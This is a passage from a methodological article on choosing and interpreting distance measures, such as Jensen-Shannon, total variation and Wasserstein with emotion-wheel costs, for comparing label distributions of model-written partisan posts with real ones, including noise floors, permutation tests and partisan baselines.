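A worse problem is that the weighted distance between two corpora can be zero even when they have no emotion in common. The proximities of any emotion to two opposite emotions always sum to one. A corpus that is half joy and half sadness therefore has a value of 0.5 for all eleven emotions after the multiplication, and so does a corpus that is half anger and half fear.

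Part of the problem is that the proximity score was designed to measure how well annotators agree about the emotions in a tweet, which is how Desai, Caragea and Li (2020) used it in *Detecting Perceived Emotions in Hurricane Disasters*. They also asked crowdworkers which of two pairs of annotations agreed more, and 88.2% of the workers' rankings matched the score's. This is decent evidence that the score reflects how people compare emotions, but it doesn't show that multiplying whole distributions by the matrix is sound.

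### Using the wheel as a table of costs

The Wasserstein distance can use the same wheel without blurring the distributions. It weights each move of a label from one emotion to another by one minus their proximity, so the weight is 0.125 for joy to love and 1 for joy to sadness.

In the running example, the steered model has too little anger, disgust and fear and too much optimism. Turning the conservatives' label shares into the model's means moving 0.167 from anger to optimism at a cost of 0.375, 0.133 from disgust at 0.625 and 0.067 from fear at 0.625. The total is 0.19. The table compares the measures:

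| | Steered model and conservatives | Liberals and conservatives | Pure joy and pure sadness | Half joy, half sadness and half anger, half fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon, unweighted | 0.37 | 0.13 | 1 | 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon after weighting | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Wasserstein with costs from the wheel | 0.19 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.50 |

Wasserstein distance is largest when the labels are opposites and smaller when they are close. In the last column, every label has to move a quarter of the way round the wheel, so the distance is 0.5.

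Emotions arranged on a circle need a different formula from the simple one for stance, because a circle has no first category and labels can move in either direction. *Transportation Distances on the Circle and Applications* (2009) gives a suitable formula. It calculates cumulative frequencies from any point on the circle and takes the differences between the two corpora. It then subtracts the median of these differences, weighted by the gaps between neighbouring emotions, multiplies the absolute values by those gaps, and adds up the results. General optimisation software gives the same answer.

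*GAIT* (2019) offers another option, a divergence whose definition of entropy accounts for similarities between categories. It can convert a distance d into a similarity of e^(−d), whereas the wheel's proximity score uses 1 − d. With e^(−d), two different distributions are no longer scored as identical. But the result is harder to explain than Wasserstein's transport cost per label, so Wasserstein is the better choice for most readers.

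### Doubts about the wheel

All of these calculations assume that the emotion wheel is accurate. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) points out that the Wasserstein metric needs a meaningful distance between categories, and psychologists don't agree on one for emotions. *A Survey on Sentiment and Emotion Analysis for Computational Literary Studies* (2018) reports the criticism that the wheel structure has no empirical support.

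The weighting suits political posts poorly in some ways. Anger and fear are opposites on the wheel, so replacing one with the other gets the largest penalty, while replacing anger with optimism gets a penalty of only 0.375. Yet He and colleagues found that the models' tweets had too little anger and too much optimism, so the weighting discounts the error that matters most. The placement of pessimism is also odd, since it makes pessimism as close to surprise as joy is to love.

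*A Circular-Structured Representation for Visual Emotion Distribution Learning* (2021) uses a different circle, Mikels' wheel. *CD-MED* (2026) bases the distance between emotions on how pleasant and how intense each one is. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and intense, so they would be close together by this measure instead of opposite each other.

Posts don't fit any of these maps neatly. Desai and colleagues found that disapproval and remorse often occurred with optimism in hurricane tweets, for example when people lamented the damage while appealing for donations.

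A cruder scheme may be easier to defend. A researcher could give a weight of 0.5 to a move between two negative or two positive emotions and a weight of 1 to a move between a negative and a positive one. In the running example, the steered model is then 0.37 from conservatives, and liberals are 0.10 from them. This puts the model 3.5 times as far from conservatives as liberals are, compared with 2.6 times under the wheel's weights. Anyone who uses weights should publish the full table, give the result under at least one other table, and report an unweighted distance.

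Moral foundations have no equivalent of the emotion wheel, which is itself contested. Because they knew of no work that models the foundations' structure, He and colleagues left them unweighted. The list of foundations is also unsettled, since Trager and colleagues split fairness in two. Even within one foundation, it is unclear how far apart the categories should be. Care and harm are opposites in one sense, but a tweet praising masks for saving lives and a tweet accusing the unmasked of killing people both express concern about suffering. In the charts from He and colleagues, models used more care and less harm than people did. That gap would look large if the researcher treated care and harm as opposites, and small if the researcher treated both as concern about suffering.

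Until someone settles this, the safest course is to set the distance between any two different moral labels to 1, which makes the Wasserstein distance equal to the total variation distance. Repeating the calculation with a distance of 0.5 between care and harm, and within each of the other virtue-and-vice pairs, would show how much of a model's moral gap is only a difference between praise and blame.

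## Whether another distance would change the verdict

Two sensible distances can disagree about which of two models is closer to real posts. Suppose that 50% of the moral labels on a group's real posts are care, 48% are fairness and 2% are purity. Model A overuses fairness, and Model B never appeals to purity at all:

| | Care | Fairness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real posts | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
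| Model A | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| Model B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0 |

| Distance from the real posts | Model A | Model B | Closer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.100 | 0.020 | B |
| Cosine | 0.020 | 0.0004 | B |
| Chi-square, real posts as reference | 0.041 | 0.020 | B |
| Kullback-Leibler, model first (bits) | 0.0296 | 0.0291 | B, barely |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (bits) | 0.007 | 0.010 | A |
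| Hellinger | 0.072 | 0.100 | A |
| Kullback-Leibler, real posts first (bits) | 0.030 | Infinite | A |

The cause is the weight that each measure gives to rare labels. Total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence are both sums with one term per label, so their totals can be split:

| | Care and fairness | Purity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, Model A | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Total variation, Model B | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
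| Jensen-Shannon divergence, Model A | 0.007 | 0 | 0.007 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence, Model B | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The missing purity label adds 0.010 to each measure. Model A's two ten-point errors add 0.100 to the total variation distance but only 0.007 to the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The divergence roughly squares each difference and divides the result by the label's share, so a missing rare label can add more to it than moderate errors on common labels.

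In this example, swapping the two corpora in the Kullback-Leibler divergence changes the conclusion about the model, as *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* warns it could.

The choice of distance can also decide whether a model passes the partisan baseline. Suppose the real posts in the example are by conservatives, Model A's row describes real liberals, and Model B is steered to write as a conservative. Model B passes by total variation, because its distance from the conservatives is a fifth of the liberals' distance, but it fails by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which places it further from the conservatives than the liberals are.

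Both answers are reasonable, because the better model depends on the use. Someone simulating a forum would probably want Model B, which misplaces 2 labels in 100 compared with Model A's 10, but a researcher studying how conservatives talk about purity could not use it.

### Studies in which the measures mostly agreed

With real data, the choice of distance often matters much less. In *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty*, Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025) studied Russian and Ukrainian military bloggers on Telegram and American conservatives and liberals on Twitter. They aligned small open models with each community by prompting them or training them on the community's earlier posts. They then suppressed the parts of each model that held knowledge of one event, to see whether the model would still react to it as the community had. For the Americans, the event was the September 2024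 debate between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump.

Each post got one label for its dominant way of framing the event, so the shares sum to one without any normalising. Conservatives, for example, often called the debate rigged, while liberals contrasted Harris's poise with Trump's behaviour. A language model labelled the models' responses, and its F1 against human labels was 0.83 on a sample of 600, about the same as on real posts. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the real community's posts, with the standard deviation over five runs:

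| Model | Conservatives | Liberals |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned, with its knowledge of the debate intact | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.02 |
| Trained on the community's posts | 0.10 ± 0.03 | 0.09 ± 0.02 |
| Given the viewpoint in a system prompt | 0.11 ± 0.03 | 0.08 ± 0.03 |
| Given the viewpoint at the start of each request | 0.14 ± 0.04 | 0.10 ± 0.03 |
| Aligned with the opposing community | 0.21 ± 0.05 | 0.34 ± 0.05 |
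| Not aligned | 0.35 ± 0.06 | 0.40 ± 0.06 |

To find out whether the measure mattered, Gerard and colleagues computed four distances for 15 pairs of conditions and correlated the results:

| | Total variation | Hellinger | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.968 | 0.999 | 0.951 |
| Total variation | | 0.961 | 0.981 |
| Hellinger | | | 0.944 |

They conclude that any of the four distances would have led to nearly the same findings. This is convincing for their main finding, that aligned models are much closer to the community than unaligned ones, because the differences are so large that no reasonable measure would reverse them.

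The highest correlations are between Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger and between total variation and cosine. The measures in each pair also rank Models A and B the same way in the example. Adding Hellinger to a study that already uses Jensen-Shannon therefore tests little, and total variation is a better second measure. The rare label in the example is also realistic, since only 8 of the 386 liberal posts about the debate complained mainly of media bias. A model whose posts never did so would resemble Model B.

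*LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compares models' labels with human ones using total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence. With broad labels, GPT-5 was closest to the human labels by both measures, followed by gpt-oss-120B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5. Changing the labels' level of detail made more difference than changing the measure. By total variation, Llama tied with GPT-5 on the detailed labels (0.57 each) but was well behind it on the broad ones (0.40 against 0.33).

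### SimBench and its uniform guess

The largest comparison comes from Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, a benchmark that combines 20 data sets of human answers to multiple-choice questions. They asked 45 models to predict how a group of people had answered, then scored each prediction against a uniform guess, which gives every option the same share:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people / uniform guess's distance from people)

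Both distances are total variation distances. A perfect prediction scores 100, a prediction no better than the uniform guess scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. If people's answers are uniform, the formula would divide by zero, so Hu and colleagues use the uniform guess's average distance over the whole data set instead. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, so its error was about 40% smaller than the uniform guess's. Ten models scored below zero.

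The score is useful for partisan posts because it helps identify models that get the basic mix of labels wrong. In the running example with four emotions, a uniform guess, which gives every emotion an equal share, is 0.25 from the conservatives. Real liberals are 0.125 away and score 50. The steered model is 0.37 away and scores −47, so it imitates conservatives less closely than the uniform guess does.

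Even when scores are measured against a uniform guess, the choice of distance can change which model scores higher. Models A and B score 68 and 94 with total variation, but 95 and 93 when Jensen-Shannon divergence replaces it in both parts of the formula.

Hu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 between total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence and conclude that the two rank models consistently. They also publish both averages for eight models. These averages correlate even more strongly, at about 0.98, yet the order changes in the middle:

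| | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.191 | 0.057 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extra reasoning | 0.195 | 0.060 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.209 | 0.070 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.211 | 0.069 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.216 | 0.069 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 0.225 | 0.079 |
| o4-mini, low effort | 0.230 | 0.082 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.231 | 0.085 |

GPT-4.1 ranks third by total variation and fifth by Jensen-Shannon divergence. The differences are tiny and could be sampling noise, but the choice of distance does change which model ranks third.

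### Studies in which the measures disagreed

In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) found a larger disagreement between measures. They had six language models reproduce a survey of 20 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's computers for attacks. Each model answered ten times as a whole group of practitioners. Agreement between models and practitioners looked high when measured as one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but it was poor for most models when measured as 1/(1 + chi-square), which also ranked the models very differently.

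Part of the drop comes from a difference in scale. In the running example, the steered model's agreement with conservatives is 0.87 by the Jensen-Shannon formula and 0.36 by the chi-square one. The score for real liberals also falls, from 0.98 to 0.89. The chi-square formula would score almost any pair of distributions lower, so a lower score is not in itself evidence of a worse match.

Giarimpampa and colleagues attribute the change in ranking to options that few practitioners chose and the models chose too often. Chi-square penalises this error heavily when the human answers are the reference. If 1% of people and 10% of a model's answers choose an option, that option adds 0.81 to chi-square. If the percentages are reversed, it adds only 0.08. This asymmetry also explains why Model B scores better on chi-square in the opening example, even though it omits a rare label altogether. Researchers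 could use chi-square to detect models that overproduce rare behaviour, but it is poor at detecting models that leave such behaviour out.

With 20 respondents, the result may also depend on a few people. Each practitioner is 5% of the sample, and if none of them chose an option, chi-square is infinite for any model that did.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the square of the Jensen-Shannon distance, but the two can rank models differently when averaged over topics. A model with distances of 0.1 and 0.5 on two topics does better than one with 0.32 on both by average distance (0.30 against 0.32) but worse by average divergence (0.13 against 0.10), because squaring gives more weight to a model's worst topics.

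### Scoring common and rare labels separately

If the disagreement comes from rare labels, one solution is to score them separately. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, where they repeatedly asked Llama 3.3 70B how likely an imaginary traveller was to choose each of 300 American airports. They compared the model's answers with each other, not with real travel data, and computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence for the five most probable airports, for all the others, and for the full list. In the later samples, the divergence was about 0.06 for the top five and 0.13 for the rest, so most of the instability was in the rare choices.

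Huang and colleagues rescaled each part to sum to one before comparing it, and they acknowledge that this inflates the figure for rare outcomes because small absolute differences become large relative ones. Rescaling also hides how much of the total each part makes up. In the opening example, rescaling would be useless because purity is the only rare label, so its share would be 1 wherever it appeared.

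Summing the terms for common and rare labels separately, as in the table for Models A and B, avoids both problems, and the two sums add up to the full distance. The researcher still has to decide which labels are rare. Huang and colleagues found that the divergence of the rare part was 2.3 times that of the common part when they counted five airports as common, and 3.7 times when they counted fifteen. For partisan posts, it makes sense to use the real posts to fix the list of rare labels in advance, for example by including every label with a share below 5%.

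### Why a high correlation can hide a reversal

Correlation measures agreement over the whole range of distances, so a few conditions far from the rest can dominate it. In Gerard and colleagues' figures for liberals, the four aligned models are between 0.05 and 0.10 from real liberals, and the other two are at 0.34 and 0.40. A second measure that gave the same six values but reversed the order of the four aligned models would still have a correlation of 0.98 with the first, higher than four of the six correlations that Gerard and colleagues report. Among the four aligned models alone, the correlation would be −0.86.

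The same problem arises when researchers compare automatic scores for translations and other texts with human judgements. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) shows that including one extremely weak English–German translation system pushed every score's correlation with human ratings above 0.97. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that the usual calculation includes pairs of systems so far apart in quality that any score would rank them correctly. In *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024), most scores' correlations with human ratings swung between positive and negative when calculated on only four systems of similar quality at a time, but were fairly stable with eight.

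Limiting a test to close competitors doesn't always change the result much. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which presents an automatic way to evaluate written reports, repeated its test on 12 of the 59 systems, the ones that the competing teams had marked as their highest priority. The rank correlation changed by only 0.01.

High correlations also don't show whether a kind of measure that the study left out would give the same verdict. All four of Gerard and colleagues' distances compare shares, so on multi-label data none of them would detect the model that is half as emotional.

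### Checking the order of close models

The most direct check is to count how many pairs of models a second measure ranks in the same order of closeness to the real posts as the main measure, which the researcher chooses in advance. The eight models in Hu and colleagues' study form 28 pairs. Total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence agree on 25 of them and give opposite orders for two, while Jensen-Shannon ties the remaining pair. These three exceptions are the pairs formed by GPT-4.1 and the two DeepSeek models, so a comparison of only those three models would find no agreement between the measures.

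The researcher should therefore repeat the count for only the models that readers would choose between, leaving out random baselines, unsteered models and obvious failures. The count should also include the partisan baseline, because a model that passes by one measure and fails by another has not clearly passed.

Total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence are a good pair for this check because they weight rare labels very differently. For emotions and moral foundations, the mean absolute difference in prevalence should be a third measure, since it also reflects how often the model expresses any emotion or moral foundation.

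If two distance measures disagree about which of two models is closer to the real text, each label's contribution to the distances usually shows why. When one rare label is responsible, the posts with that label are worth reading, because there may be only a handful and the classifier may have mislabelled them. If the labels are correct, the paper can report that one model is better on the common labels and the other on the rare one, without declaring either the closer match overall.

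## How large a distance is large

The Jensen-Shannon distance runs from 0 to 1, but neither end helps much in judging a score of 0.37. Two samples from the same people never score exactly 0, and real and model-written political posts always share some emotions, so they never score 1. The two most useful reference points in between are the noise floor, which is the distance that chance alone produces, and the partisan baseline, which is the distance between the two real partisan groups.

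### Why two samples from one source differ

If a researcher randomly splits 200 tweets by conservatives into two sets of 100, one set might have 53 angry tweets and the other 46. Chance differences like this don't cancel out across labels, because a distance includes the size of each difference but not its direction.

The expected size of the result is easy to derive if every text has exactly one of K labels. Let the true share of label i be pᵢ, and let the samples have n and m texts.

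1. When two distributions are close, their Jensen-Shannon divergence in natural logarithms is about one eighth of the sum of (difference in share)² / pᵢ.
2. The share of label i in a sample of n texts has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n. The expected squared difference between the two samples is therefore pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(1/n + 1/m).
3. Dividing by pᵢ leaves (1 − pᵢ)(1/n + 1/m). The shares sum to one, so adding this over all K labels gives (K − 1)(1/n + 1/m).

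The result is:

expected divergence ≈ (K − 1)/8 × (1/n + 1/m)

With eleven emotions and 100 texts a side, this is 10/8 × 0.02 = 0.025. Dividing by ln 2 gives 0.036 bits, and the square root is a distance of 0.19, with no real difference at all. About one comparison in twenty would exceed 0.26. Here are the expected distances in base 2 for other cases:

| | 100 texts a side | 500 texts a side | 2,000 texts a side |
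|---|---|---|---|
| 3 stances | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 4 emotions | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 11 emotions | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Halving the noise takes four times as many texts. The formula overstates the noise if some labels are so rare that neither sample contains them, because those labels add nothing to the distance.

The smaller sample largely determines the noise floor. If He and colleagues had kept the abortion topic, which had only 90 liberal tweets, the noise floor for eleven emotions would have been 0.14 whether they compared those tweets with 2,000 generated tweets or a million. Their minimum of 1,000 tweets from each side keeps it near 0.05.

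Unequal sample sizes can also make a model appear to lean politically. Suppose that liberals, conservatives and a model all express eleven emotions at identical rates, and that the sample contains 2,000 texts from the model, 2,000 from liberals and 100 from conservatives. The model's measured distance will be about 0.04 from liberals and 0.14 from conservatives, so it will look liberal.

Noise also inflates the measured distance between corpora that really differ. It roughly adds to the divergence, which is the square of the distance, so small distances grow proportionally more than large ones. In the running example, with only 100 independent labels per corpus, the expected distance between liberals and conservatives would rise from 0.13 to about 0.17, while the steered model's distance from conservatives would rise only from 0.37 to 0.38. The model would then appear 2.3 times as far from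 conservatives as liberals are, instead of 2.8 times, so small samples make it look better than it is. Subtracting the expected noise from the divergence before taking the square root removes most of this error.

The noise in total variation distance also depends on how evenly the texts are spread over the labels. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 300 times for the best music album ever and got only two different answers. When they added that the user disliked *The Dark Side of the Moon*, they got eleven, and samples of the same size varied more. They conclude that no single number of runs is enough for every task.

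In their main experiment, noise could easily be mistaken for an effect. The experiment used 50 runs per condition and treated a change of more than 6 percentage points in the leading album's frequency as real. At the highest temperature setting, the leading album made up 82% of the answers. Two sets of 50 runs with that same underlying frequency would differ by more than 6 points about a third of the time.

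### Several labels per text and several texts per author

The formula needs independent texts with one label each, and political posts usually break both conditions.

When texts carry several labels, pooled shares are less noisy than the formula implies, because each text supplies more than one label. But a text with two labels can't be counted as two texts, because its labels aren't independent. For pooled shares, K − 1 in the formula becomes K/L − Q/L², where L is the average number of labels per text and Q is the average of the square of that number. If every tweet had exactly two of eleven emotions, this would be 11/2 − 4/4 = 4.5 instead of 10, and the noise floor for 100 tweets a side would fall from 0.19 to 0.13.

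The average yes-or-no divergence avoids the problem because it treats each label as a separate question with two answers. Its expected value from chance alone is (1/n + 1/m)/8 in natural logarithms, however many labels there are. With 100 posts on each side, this is 0.0036 bits, about half the 0.007-bit divergence between liberals and conservatives in the running example.

Authors who post often increase the noise, because tweets by the same author resemble each other. If every author wrote b tweets and two tweets by the same author have a correlation of ρ on a label, the expected divergence grows by a factor of 1 + (b − 1)ρ. *GEMCo* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and colleagues, 2026) measured correlations of 0.03 to 0.04 between passages from the same counselling conversation. At a correlation of 0.04, 2,000 tweets by 40 authors give about as much information as 680 independent tweets, and the noise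 floor for eleven emotions with one label per tweet rises from 0.04 to 0.07. The noise floor would be higher still if the authors posted the same complaint every day.

Resampling handles both problems without a formula. The researcher draws authors at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original corpus, keeps all of each author's posts with all their labels, and recalculates the distance. Repeating this a thousand times or more shows how much the distance depends on who happened to be in the corpus. If every author has only one post, this is the same as resampling whole texts.

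Posts generated from the same prompt also resemble each other. He et al. used ten wordings of each prompt. To generalise to other wordings, a researcher should resample the wordings as well as the posts, although ten wordings are too few for a precise interval.

### Measuring the noise by splitting real data

Splitting a human corpus in half and measuring the distance between the halves shows the noise directly. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) used this method to study whether models can imitate people with a given combination of characteristics, such as Black Republicans. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, predicted how 1,000 people with one, two or three characteristics would answer questions from 15 Pew surveys.

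The real groups were often small, so even a perfect prediction would not have matched them exactly. For every group with at least 40 respondents, Rennard and Xypolopoulos divided the respondents into random halves and computed the total variation distance between the halves' answers:

| Characteristics named | Distance between halves | GPT-4o-mini's distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.079 | 0.212 |
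| Two | 0.120 | 0.238 |
| Three | 0.147 | 0.269 |

More specific descriptions match fewer people, so the groups shrink and the noise rises by about as much as the model's error does. This could explain why the model appears to get worse as the descriptions become more specific.

They also derived the distance that a perfect model would score against n respondents:

expected total variation distance ≈ ½ × √(2/(πn)) × Σ √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

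For a question with four equally popular answers, the formula gives a distance of about 0.15 with 20 respondents and 0.07 with 100. When real groups were split in half, the distance between the halves was 1.01 to 1.02 times what the formula predicted, so it is accurate enough to use for groups too small to split.

The distance between halves is expected to be twice a perfect model's distance from the full groups, because each half has half as many respondents as the full group and both sides of the comparison are noisy. GPT-4o-mini's errors are 1.8 to 2.7 times the distance between halves, so they are roughly 4 to 5 times the error expected from a perfect model.

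Rennard and Xypolopoulos avoided a false finding by correcting for noise. The raw errors were largest for unusual combinations such as Republican atheists, as would be expected if models struggle with people who defy stereotypes, but this pattern disappeared across the full data after the correction. For Republican atheists, 0.099 of the 0.277 error was expected noise, and the remaining 0.178 was lower than the average for typical combinations. A study of partisan posts could also mistake noise for model error in any small subgroup, such as young conservatives who post about abortion.

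Model predictions also vary between runs. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos repeated one survey four times with GPT-4o-mini, its predictions for the same group and question differed by about 0.119 between runs, which is more than the difference between halves of the real groups defined by a single characteristic. The errors averaged over all questions barely changed.

### Matching the sample sizes

A noise floor should come from samples of the same sizes as those in the comparison it is used to judge. Steigerwald and colleagues compared 124 confidential email counselling conversations with 86 invented or role-played ones that they could publish. People wrote all of them, but as with model-written text, the question is whether a substitute matches the real thing.

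They labelled the counsellors' strategies and the clients' emotions, and first estimated the noise by splitting the real conversations into two halves of 62. Those halves are smaller than the two corpora, so they differ more by chance. In a second test, the researchers drew groups of 86 and 124 with replacement from the real conversations. The table gives Jensen-Shannon divergences in bits:

| | 9 strategies | 7 emotions | 28 emotions |
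|---|---|---|---|
| Real and substitute conversations | 0.0035 | 0.0036 | 0.0087 |
| Two halves of the real ones, average | 0.0016 | 0.0013 | 0.0057 |
| Matched sizes, average | 0.0009 | 0.0008 | 0.0034 |
| Matched sizes, 95th percentile | 0.0020 | 0.0017 | 0.0057 |

The gap in strategies is only just outside the normal range when compared with the halves, at the 96th percentile. All three gaps are clearly larger than chance would produce when compared with groups of matched sizes. The changes in noise fit the formula well. Its factor of 1/n + 1/m predicts that matching the sizes will cut the noise by 39%, and the noise fell by about 40%. Going from 7 emotions to 28 should multiply the noise by 4.5, and it rose by a factor of about 4.3.

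Both tests kept each conversation whole. Shuffling single passages would have broken up each client's typical mood and made the noise look too small.

To judge whether the gap was large, Steigerwald and colleagues also measured the distance from the real conversations to two English counselling collections, as an upper reference point. With a coarser division of the texts, the substitute's gap in strategies was 0.020, compared with 0.27 and 0.31 for the English collections. Its gap in emotions was 0.017, compared with 0.044 and 0.051. They call the substitute's gap detectable but small. That is fair for strategies, but for emotions it depends on reporting the divergence rather than the distance. The Jensen-Shannon distances for emotions are 0.13, 0.21 and 0.23, so the substitute is about 60% as far from the real conversations as the English collections, which differ in both language and format.

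The upper reference point is partly a matter of choice. Steigerwald and colleagues note that news articles would have been trivially far from the real data, while another collection of German counselling emails would have been almost as close to it as the real data is to itself. A researcher can always make a gap look small by choosing a more distant reference corpus, so the choice needs a justification that readers can assess.

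### How far people are from each other

Human annotators also disagree about individual texts, and this disagreement is a useful standard for models that label text. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, at least three people labelled each passage for solidarity or hostility towards migrants. The votes of three language models formed a second distribution for the same passage, and the researchers averaged the Jensen-Shannon divergence over passages:

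| | Detailed labels | Broad labels |
|---|---|---|
| People and other people | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Three models and people | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Single models and people | 0.47–0.50 | 0.25–0.34 |
| Shuffled model labels and people | 0.69 | 0.47 |

On the detailed labels, the models' divergence of 0.39 should be judged against the human level of 0.35. It is only 12% of the way from the human level to the level for shuffled labels. On the broad labels the divergence is lower, but it is 29% of the way, so the models do worse relative to people on the easier task.

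Even this comparison favours the models somewhat. The human figure comes from dividing a handful of annotators into two groups, and having so few votes in each group raises it. Three models also come closer to the annotators than one does partly because their votes can split. If annotators divide evenly between two labels, a single model that picks one of them is 0.31 bits away, while three models that split two to one are 0.02 bits away.

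These figures measure disagreement about individual passages, so they are on a different scale from the distances between corpora. Shuffling the models' labels among the passages would leave the labels' overall frequencies unchanged, so a comparison of whole corpora couldn't detect it.

### Permutation tests

*Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* objects to bare distances on the grounds that the choice of measure is often arbitrary and that nobody can say which values count as large. Its remedy is a permutation test, which asks how often chance would produce a result as extreme as the observed one:

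1. Compute the distance between the human and model answers.
2. Put all the answers in one pool.
3. Deal them out again at random into two groups of the original sizes, ignoring who or what produced them.
4. Compute the distance between the new groups, and repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.
5. The p-value is the fraction of random deals that give a distance at least as large as the original.

If people and the model answer in the same way, the original grouping is just another random grouping. Researchers usually reject that assumption when the p-value is below 0.05.

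The researchers applied the test, using a statistic like chi-square, to GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old model. They prompted it to answer 498 survey questions that divide Americans, posing as members of groups defined by age, race, income and other traits. For every group, the test rejected equality on at least 75% of the questions, whereas a perfect imitation would have failed on about 5%. The share of groups for which the model failed rose from about 35% on the most one-sided questions to nearly all on the most divisive ones.

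The test is a better response to the complaint about what counts as a large distance than to the complaint that the measures are arbitrary, because researchers still have to choose a statistic.

It also assumes that all the answers are independent, which fails for posts by prolific authors. Treating each author as a unit doesn't fully solve this, because one person's fifty posts are not interchangeable with a single generated post. One solution is to use one random post per author. When a model replaces real comments, the researcher can instead toss a coin for each author and, on heads, swap all of that person's comments with the model's replacements. This keeps each author's posts together, and each comment and its replacement in the same conversation.

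### Why significance does not measure size

With enough texts, a permutation test will detect any difference, even a trivial one. If 50% of real posts and 51% of a model's are angry, a standard test detects the difference about half the time with 19,000 independent posts in each sample, and nearly always with 100,000. Some of He and colleagues' topics have more than a million tweets from one political side. No model will match real people to within a fraction of a point on every label, so a test on corpora of that size will find a difference for any model.

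Small samples cause the opposite problem. In the running example, 50% of conservative posts and 45% of liberal ones are angry. With 100 posts from each side, a test would detect this difference only about one time in nine. A researcher who treated a non-significant result as proof of a match could validate almost any model by collecting too little data.

Rejection rates are hard to compare between groups when their sample sizes differ. If a survey has more white respondents than Black ones, a model with equal errors for both will fail more tests for the white respondents. It is best to use the test to check whether a gap is real, and the distance and its interval to describe how big the gap is.

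### What the partisan baseline shows

The partisan baseline compares the model's error with the difference between liberals and conservatives, which people already recognise. In the running example, liberals' posts match the emotional mix of conservatives' posts more closely than the steered model's posts do.

Passing is weaker evidence than failing. Suppose a model asked to write as a conservative reproduces liberals' emotions perfectly. Its distance from conservatives would equal the baseline, which is the distance between liberals and conservatives, so any slight move closer to conservatives would make it pass. The baseline is therefore good for rejecting models, but a model that scores just below it may still be useless for simulating conservatives.

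The baseline also changes with the topic, as in this invented example:

| | Liberals and conservatives | Model and conservatives | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic on which the parties sound alike | 0.04 | 0.08 | 2.0 |
| Topic on which they sound different | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.8 |

The model fails on the topic where it is close to conservatives, even though it passes on a topic where it is three times as far from them. Averaging the ratios gives 1.4, which looks like a failure, while dividing the average distances gives 0.165 / 0.17 = 0.97, which looks like a narrow pass. Dividing the averages is safer, because a topic with a tiny baseline can dominate an average of ratios. A baseline of 0.04 may also be pure noise, since 2,000 posts per side scored on eleven emotions would produce that distance even if the two sides did not really differ.

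Assigning authors to the wrong corpus also shrinks the baseline. In the running example, if a fifth of the posts in each human corpus belonged in the other, the baseline would fall from 0.13 to 0.08, and the model would appear 4.4 times as far from conservatives as liberals are, instead of 2.8 times.

Variation within one party provides a standard of comparison that doesn't depend on how much the parties disagree. A researcher could measure the distance between conservatives' posts in two neighbouring months, or between their posts on two platforms. If the model's text is closer to conservatives' posts than one month's posts are to the next month's, the remaining gap hardly matters for most purposes. Comparison with a uniform guess, as in SimBench, would add a much easier test that only a very poor imitation should fail.

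### What to report, and in what order

A report should start with the noise floor, followed by the partisan baseline, the model's distance and the interval around it. Readers then know what chance and politics produce before they see the model's score. For the running example, with 2,000 independent labels per corpus, the figures would be:

| | Jensen-Shannon distance | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Noise floor | 0.02 | Below 0.04 in 95% of random splits |
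| Real liberals and conservatives | 0.13 | 0.10 to 0.16 |
| Steered model and conservatives | 0.37 | 0.34 to 0.39 |

The noise floor should use the same sample sizes, labels and topics as the comparison with the model, and it should keep each author's posts together. Each topic needs its own floor and baseline because both can vary a lot between topics.

A distance can't be negative and chance always pushes it above zero, so even the interval around the distance between two halves of one corpus would normally exclude zero. Resampling also adds noise to the noise already in the data, which shifts the interval upwards. Steigerwald and colleagues' interval for the gap in emotions runs from 0.0016 to 0.0082 around an estimate of 0.0036. Comparing this gap with the noise floor shows that it is real, which the interval alone could not show.

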